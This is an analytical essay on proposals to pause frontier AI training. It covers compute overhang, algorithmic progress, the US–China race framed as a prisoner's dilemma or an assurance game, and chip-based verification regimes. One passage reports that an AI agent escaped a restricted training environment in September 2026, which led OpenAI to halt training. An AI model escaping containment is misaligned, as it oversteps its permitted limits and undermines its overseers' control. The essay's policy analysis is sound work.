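
This evidence makes a full return to trend look unlikely, but it is weaker evidence against a partial leap. Very few technologies have gone through a ban that was later lifted completely while their main ingredient kept improving. The land speed record is the closest case, and it did leap ahead. Heninger explains that racing cars were a negligible part of the market for jet engines, so the engines improved without them, whereas AI is a large part of the market for chips. But during a pause on training, demand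 for chips to run existing models could keep chips improving, as demand from aircraft did for jet engines.

### Freezing the research as well

PauseAI's most direct answer is to pause relevant improvements in chips and algorithms too. If that worked, hardly any overhang would build up during the pause. Elmore has described a narrower pause that would not restrict general work on hardware and software, though she is open to restricting both.

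A freeze on chips would face powerful opponents. One commenter on Karnofsky's essay thought that a freeze of more than ten years would effectively dismantle companies like Nvidia, and that the public would not accept the job losses. PauseAI concedes that a freeze on algorithms would be even harder to enforce, because software is harder to trace than hardware. Inspectors can find a large data centre more easily than a better training method, which may be a few pages of mathematics.

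A limit on training would slow this research to some extent, because some improvements only show their full benefit at large scale. Epoch AI describes experiments in which switching from an older design to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 6.3 in small training runs and 26 in runs thirty times larger. Researchers who could not train large models might never discover how useful such an idea was. But Epoch AI also reports in the same article that AI had recently improved for a year without much growth in training compute, probably because of better data. A limit on compute would not have prevented that improvement.

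Any algorithmic progress that continues during a pause also weakens the compute limit. If efficiency tripled each year, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would take 10^25, PauseAI's limit, in about two years. With a tenfold gain each year, that would take one year, and at MIRI's rate about seven months. Elmore accepts that regulators would have to "govern more and more" over time, and wants any law on a pause to provide for monitoring algorithms.

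PauseAI's limit on capability is meant to close this gap, but it makes the overhang worse. If governments limited only compute, developers could use better algorithms as they found them. Researchers could then study slowly improving models, and the leap at the end would come mostly from chips and money. Under a limit on capability, better algorithms would pile up unused until the pause ended. So unless governments can stop the research itself, they have to choose between letting models improve during the pause and accepting a bigger jump when it ends.

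Stopping the research might not prevent a leap either. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* finds that if advanced AI is close, pausing work on software efficiency can greatly increase the maximum speed of a later takeoff. Once AI systems could do the research, they might very quickly find the improvements that the pause had left undiscovered.

### Lifting the pause on a condition

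PauseAI's other answer is its condition for resuming, which would also cover models trained on better hardware. If researchers could make any system safe, a leap would do little harm. But they are more likely to find safety methods that work on the models they can study, and those methods might fail on a model trained with a thousand times as much effective compute. The condition would therefore also have to limit how much more effective compute the first models after the pause could use.

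Karnofsky's ideal pause has such a limit. Developers could advance only as far as the risk of catastrophe stayed negligible, and would then pause again. He thinks it plausible that this should go on for decades. Belrose objects that even during a gradual phase-out, the compute that developers could legally use would grow faster than it would have without a pause. That is true if compute has to return to the old trend by the end of the phase-out. But regulators could raise the limit at the old pace, or more slowly, and accept that AI would remain less advanced than it would otherwise have been.

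All of this depends on governments sticking to the condition when companies can see how much they would gain if it were dropped. Heninger is fairly optimistic, because the coalition that wins a temporary ban is usually still there when the ban is due to end, and the industry that opposes it has less money than before. Governments therefore tend to extend bans or replace them with strict rules. If he is right, Belrose's sudden ending becomes less likely and Barnett's endless pause becomes more likely. Critics can't expect both, although a pause could last for many years and then collapse, which would release the largest overhang.

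Karnofsky judged a pause mostly by how durable it would be. He thought it would probably be good if Congress, with broad public support, passed a law stopping larger training runs until there was a scientific way to bound the risks, even if the law did nothing about chips or algorithms. But he thought a pause by executive order would be bad if enforcement was patchy, chips and algorithms kept improving, and the next party in power was likely to overturn it.

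## The objection that rivals would race ahead

Even a pause that left no overhang could fail if only some developers stopped. Critics argue that a company or country that pauses would lose ground to rivals that keep going, leaving the world no safer.

### The lead that pays for caution

Suppose the most careful AI company is six months ahead of a reckless competitor. It can spend up to six months testing its best model and still be first. If it stops for a year, the reckless company takes the lead and decides how to build the most powerful systems. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it. If so, it matters a great deal which company leads. One participant in the discussion of *AI pause will likely backfire* thinks a halt by a single company or country "differentially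 advantages the least responsible actors".

PauseAI accepts part of this objection. It notes that people worried about AI risk founded OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, and that a pause might give less careful companies time to catch up. It answers that this would be a fair concern if the pause had a fixed length, but the pause it proposes would end only once developers could prove their systems safe. That answer is reasonable for companies bound by the pause, but it doesn't address companies outside it.

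Companies have shown that they can stop briefly. OpenAI halted training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an AI agent escaped from a restricted training environment. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the company as saying this came "at a real competitive cost". *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that Anthropic delayed training its next frontier model by six weeks, though not because of an accident. A company with a lead of a few months can stop for a few weeks without losing it, but the groups want a pause that might last for decades.

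Carl Shulman, a longtime AI risk researcher, made the argument about countries in May 2025, in the discussion below Sharpe's *What if we just…didn't build AGI?* (2025). He wrote that the closer the race between countries as AI nears superintelligence, the less slack anyone has for alignment. He argued that without an agreement strong enough to last, an American slowdown would narrow the gap and raise the risk of catastrophe. It would also leave the United States less able to pause later, when a pause would matter most.

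### A prisoner's dilemma

PauseAI largely agrees with this diagnosis. It calls the situation a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both stopped. PauseAI's *Building the Pause Button* attributes this to the fact that a country keeps most of the benefits of going faster, while the whole world shares the danger. PauseAI proposes a treaty that punishes countries for breaking it. The group thinks economic sanctions may be enough, but says military intervention "might be necessary in extreme cases".

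In the discussion of Sharpe's essay, Barnett disputes the diagnosis. He argues that extinction would kill the people who built the system along with everyone else, and that the benefits of AI would also spread widely. He thinks labs race because they believe the risk is low, and he sees this as a disagreement about facts.

An example shows what is right in both views. Suppose a government values winning the race at 100, a pause by both sides at 80, losing the race at 20 and extinction at 0. Superintelligence has a chance *p* of killing everyone, whoever builds it. If the rival has paused, racing is worth 100 × (1 − *p*), which is more than the 80 from pausing only if *p* is below 20%. If the rival is racing, racing too gives an even chance of winning and is worth 60 × (1 − *p*), while pausing is worth 20 × (1 − *p*).

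At a risk of 10%, the government should race whether or not its rival does, so PauseAI is right to call the situation a prisoner's dilemma. At 30%, racing against a paused rival is worth only 70, so the government would rather pause too, though it would still race if the rival did. Game theorists call this an assurance game, because each side is willing to stop if it is sure the other has.

Barnett is therefore right that beliefs about the risk matter a great deal, but shared danger would remove the coordination problem only if governments hardly minded losing the race.

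The difference also affects what a treaty has to do. In a prisoner's dilemma it must punish cheats, and neither sanctions nor force is a very credible threat against the United States or China, which both have nuclear weapons. In an assurance game it mainly has to reassure each side, which inspectors can do. So the groups' campaign to convince governments of the danger is part of their answer to the race objection. Shulman agrees that the American and Chinese governments could stop their own companies if they took the risk seriously enough, but he thinks they would need far more conviction to do it while facing foreign competition.

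### Whether one country should go first

PauseAI is less clear about what a country should do before there is a treaty. In its October 2024 proposal, PauseAI wrote that "individual countries can and should implement this measure right now," and singled out the United States and California. In the next paragraph, it wrote that nobody can expect a country to pause for long if others don't. Elsewhere it says a national pause might be worse than no pause, because it could let "potentially worse actors" get ahead.

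Someone in the discussion of Sharpe's essay quoted the line about individual countries and asked Elmore whether PauseAI was advocating a unilateral pause. She replied that the line refers to everyone's moral duty to stop advancing dangerous capabilities whether or not others do, though ideally all would pause. Speaking for herself and not PauseAI US, she added that unilateral pauses would make the world safer than no pauses, because they would slow development everywhere. In her view, if the United States stopped, its competitors would have no new American frontier research to imitate and would take longer to reach the same insights.

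A commenter called Larks put a similar point to Shulman, suggesting that a pause in the leading country might slow its rival if the rival had been copying the leader's models and smuggling its chips. The rival might also feel less need to hurry and so pause too, or it might gain such a large lead that it had more slack than anyone had before. Shulman thought these last two outcomes less likely. He saw some truth in the point about copying, but replied that the gap would still close and that most of the slowing would come early, when it matters less.

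Elmore's point about the speed of progress and Shulman's about the size of the lead can both be right. Suppose the United States is three months ahead of China and two years away from dangerous AI when it stops. China can still copy everything the Americans have already released, so it catches up in about three months. After that it has to make its own discoveries. If this halves its speed (a guess, since nobody knows the real figure), it needs another four years to reach dangerous AI. The world gains more than two years, as Elmore says. But if the United States resumed after one year, it would be four and a half months behind.

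Whether that is a good trade depends partly on whether anyone can control superintelligence. If StopAI is right that nobody can, who builds it hardly matters, and the two years are almost pure gain. PauseAI thinks careful developers might eventually succeed, so it has more reason to care who is ahead.

People outside the groups disagree about the same question. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei published an essay in September 2026 calling for a slowdown. In the essay, he also claimed that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks why anyone should assume that Americans would still control AI if it became powerful enough to decide everything.

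Larks also suggested imagining how good it would be if China credibly paused on its own, and then asking how many of the same reasons apply to the United States. Fewer apply than the comparison suggests, because China is behind. A Chinese pause would widen the gap and give the United States more time to work on safety, while an American pause would at first narrow it.

Shulman compares a unilateral American pause to NATO destroying all its nuclear weapons and hoping for the best. He favours treaties to reduce arsenals and doesn't mind small unilateral cuts that leave a deterrent. He thinks campaigners should ask for an agreement between states. Elmore had argued that asking for less than a full pause weakens the campaign's bargaining position, but an agreement between states is at least as large a demand and is already PauseAI's main one. PauseAI would lose little by dropping the line about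 individual countries, or it could ask each country to pass a law that takes effect when its main rivals pass one too.

### Checking that everyone has stopped

Inspectors would start with the chips, because very few companies can make them. PauseAI points out that only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and that ASML depends on the German company Zeiss for its optics. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes roughly 90% of modern AI chips. ASML's machines have remote kill switches, so PauseAI thinks the pause button already exists "in some important ways". Using the switches would stop the supply of new chips but leave existing ones running.

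*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), which Meindertsma co-wrote, describes a fuller system. Manufacturers would report to an international registry how many advanced chips they make and who buys them. Each chip would carry a cryptographic identifier so that inspectors could follow it from owner to owner. Cloud companies would check the identity and plans of anyone renting a large amount of compute, much as banks check their customers. Governments would set production quotas and license exports.

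They also propose controls on the chips themselves:

| Control | How it would work | Time to develop | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licences | A chip stops or slows down after a set amount of computation until its owner gets a new licence | Within a year, through a firmware update | Owners could tamper with the firmware or forge licences |
| Network limits | Regulators cap how many chips can work together, or how fast they exchange data | Under a year | New training methods need about a hundredth of the bandwidth |
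| Compute caps | A second processor, sealed in a tamper-proof box with the chip, counts operations and halts at the limit | Several years | Developers could split one large training run into many small ones |
| Locked models | The chip encrypts a trained model until an oversight body releases the key | One to five years | The developer can still misuse the model internally |

The controls that are quickest to introduce are the easiest to get around. Al Ramiah and colleagues admit that the hardware for tamper-proof caps does not exist yet, and that their plan assumes political will and international cooperation that may never come. They would therefore combine several controls with audits and surprise inspections. PauseAI also suggests using satellite images, electricity records, customs data and whistleblowers, but each of these has gaps. For example, a government could put a data centre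 underground or hide its power use among that of heavy industry.

How hard it is to hide a training run depends on the limit. PauseAI says that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips. Each can do at most 312 trillion operations a second. At 40% of that speed, the time they need to reach PauseAI's limit of 10^25 FLOP is

10^25 / (25,000 × 312 × 10^12 × 0.4) ≈ 3.2 million seconds

or about 37 days. A cluster of 100,000 newer H100 chips, each with a top speed of 989 trillion operations a second, would take about three days.

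Inspectors could probably find either cluster. But a cheat willing to take about a year could reach the same limit with 2,500 A100s, which would cost $25 million at PauseAI's figure of $10,000 each, or with only 800 H100s. Either of these smaller clusters would be much easier to hide. If the limit were 100 times higher, the cheat would need about 80,000 H100s for a year. A low limit leaves a larger safety margin, but inspectors would have to track much smaller groups of chips, and better algorithms would keep pushing the necessary limit down.

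### Intrusive enforcement

Belrose doubts that a global pause could ever achieve what its supporters want. Even if it could, she thinks the global institutions needed to enforce it would create an unacceptable risk of permanent tyranny (*AI pause will likely backfire*), a concern similar to the fear of a police state that Barnett raised.

Most of the measures Al Ramiah and colleagues propose would affect chip factories, data centres and cloud companies, and few other people would notice them. They also suggest publishing the designs of the control hardware, and requiring several parties to approve the release of a locked model, so that no single government would have to be trusted with everything. These precautions are sensible, but a body that can withhold licences from most of the world's AI chips would still have enormous power.

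PauseAI's ideas about software are more worrying. It suggests that governments could restrict dangerous AI software with the enforcement mechanisms they use against child pornography. Regulators would then be looking for forbidden ideas as well as chips, and many of those ideas would have legitimate uses. The groups can reasonably reply that a treaty on large data centres does not require this today, but that reply is weaker if the pause lasts until small clusters are dangerous.

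### Lessons from weapons treaties

Al Ramiah and colleagues take the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as one of their main models. It has 191 members, and its inspectors have uncovered undeclared enrichment facilities in Iran and discrepancies in North Korea's declarations. But North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and now has nuclear weapons. The chemical weapons treaty has 193 members, and inspectors have verified the destruction of virtually all declared stockpiles, but the treaty did not prevent chemical attacks in Syria. Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that both treaties struggle with powerful or uncooperative states.

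These precedents show that inspectors can do difficult technical work in countries that don't trust each other. They are less encouraging about persuading the countries in the lead to stop. The nuclear treaty let five countries keep their weapons while the other members agreed not to build any, but a pause would require the United States and China to give up the most.

The ban on biological weapons, which took effect in 1975, is a closer match. Sharpe notes that the United States helped bring it about by ending its own offensive programme first, which supports Elmore's view that going first can help. Her critics can point to the huge secret programme that the Soviet Union then ran in breach of the treaty. The United States could tolerate this cheating because it had more effective weapons. Sharpe concedes that the incentives to build advanced AI may be much stronger, and that checking compliance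 would probably be far harder than counting missile silos.

### What has changed by late 2026

The American lead now looks short. In December 2026, Sebastian Raschka used benchmark scores to estimate in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best model anyone can download, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. The real lead could be longer if American companies are holding back stronger models.

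A three-month lead supports the critics' case against a unilateral pause, because the United States would lose it almost at once. But such a short lead is also a weak reason to forgo a treaty. Three months is too little time for much alignment research, and the groups can reasonably question what the race is protecting. A small gap is also to be expected if Chinese developers learn a lot from American work, as Elmore assumes, though it doesn't prove that they do.

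PauseAI is inconsistent about how far chip controls can hold China back. In one place it says that the United States, the Netherlands and Taiwan control the supply tightly enough to keep AI chips from any uncooperative state. But *Building the Pause Button* says that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC is catching up rapidly, and that by 2024 it could make AI chips on a 7-nanometre process, as used for the A100, though with many defects. A country that can make a few thousand chips as good as the A100 could exceed PauseAI's limit without importing any.

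Kimi's performance also shows that export controls have not kept its developers far from the frontier, whether they used Chinese, imported or rented chips. ASML's monopoly could still make it hard for China to build the far larger clusters that a frontier model may need in future. Chip controls are therefore better at slowing a rival than at stopping one, which makes China's agreement necessary.

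PauseAI has long disputed the claim that China would never agree to a pause, and the diplomacy of 2026 gives PauseAI's position some support. After a summit in September, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* that Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account called for keeping AI "always under human control". A treaty would have to start with talks like these, but neither government has announced a limit on training or agreed to let the other inspect its data centres, so critics can still argue that a pause in 2026 would in practice be unilateral.

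Other proposals now come closer to what the groups want. The AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, has called for a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China that would delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look*. The plan would let several companies in several countries keep advancing slowly, so it falls short of a pause, but it requires the same kind of agreement.

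OpenAI's leaders have also come to accept part of the argument. At a staff meeting in September, Altman discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rival labs, Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. On 30 November, he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that labs agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. The limits would loosen as safety methods improved, and a lab would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. They want shared rules so that cautious labs don't fall behind, which is essentially the problem PauseAI sees in the race.

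Altman and Brockman's proposal does much less to solve the problem. Constantin points out that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that labs obeyed it or what would happen to a lab that didn't. They suggest measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that the score is hard to compare between labs and misses some of the gains from letting models reason at length. The Chinese news site ifeng notes that OpenAI calculated its published scores on its own private code, so outsiders can't check them. Rivals deciding whether to stop would learn more from inspections that count chips.
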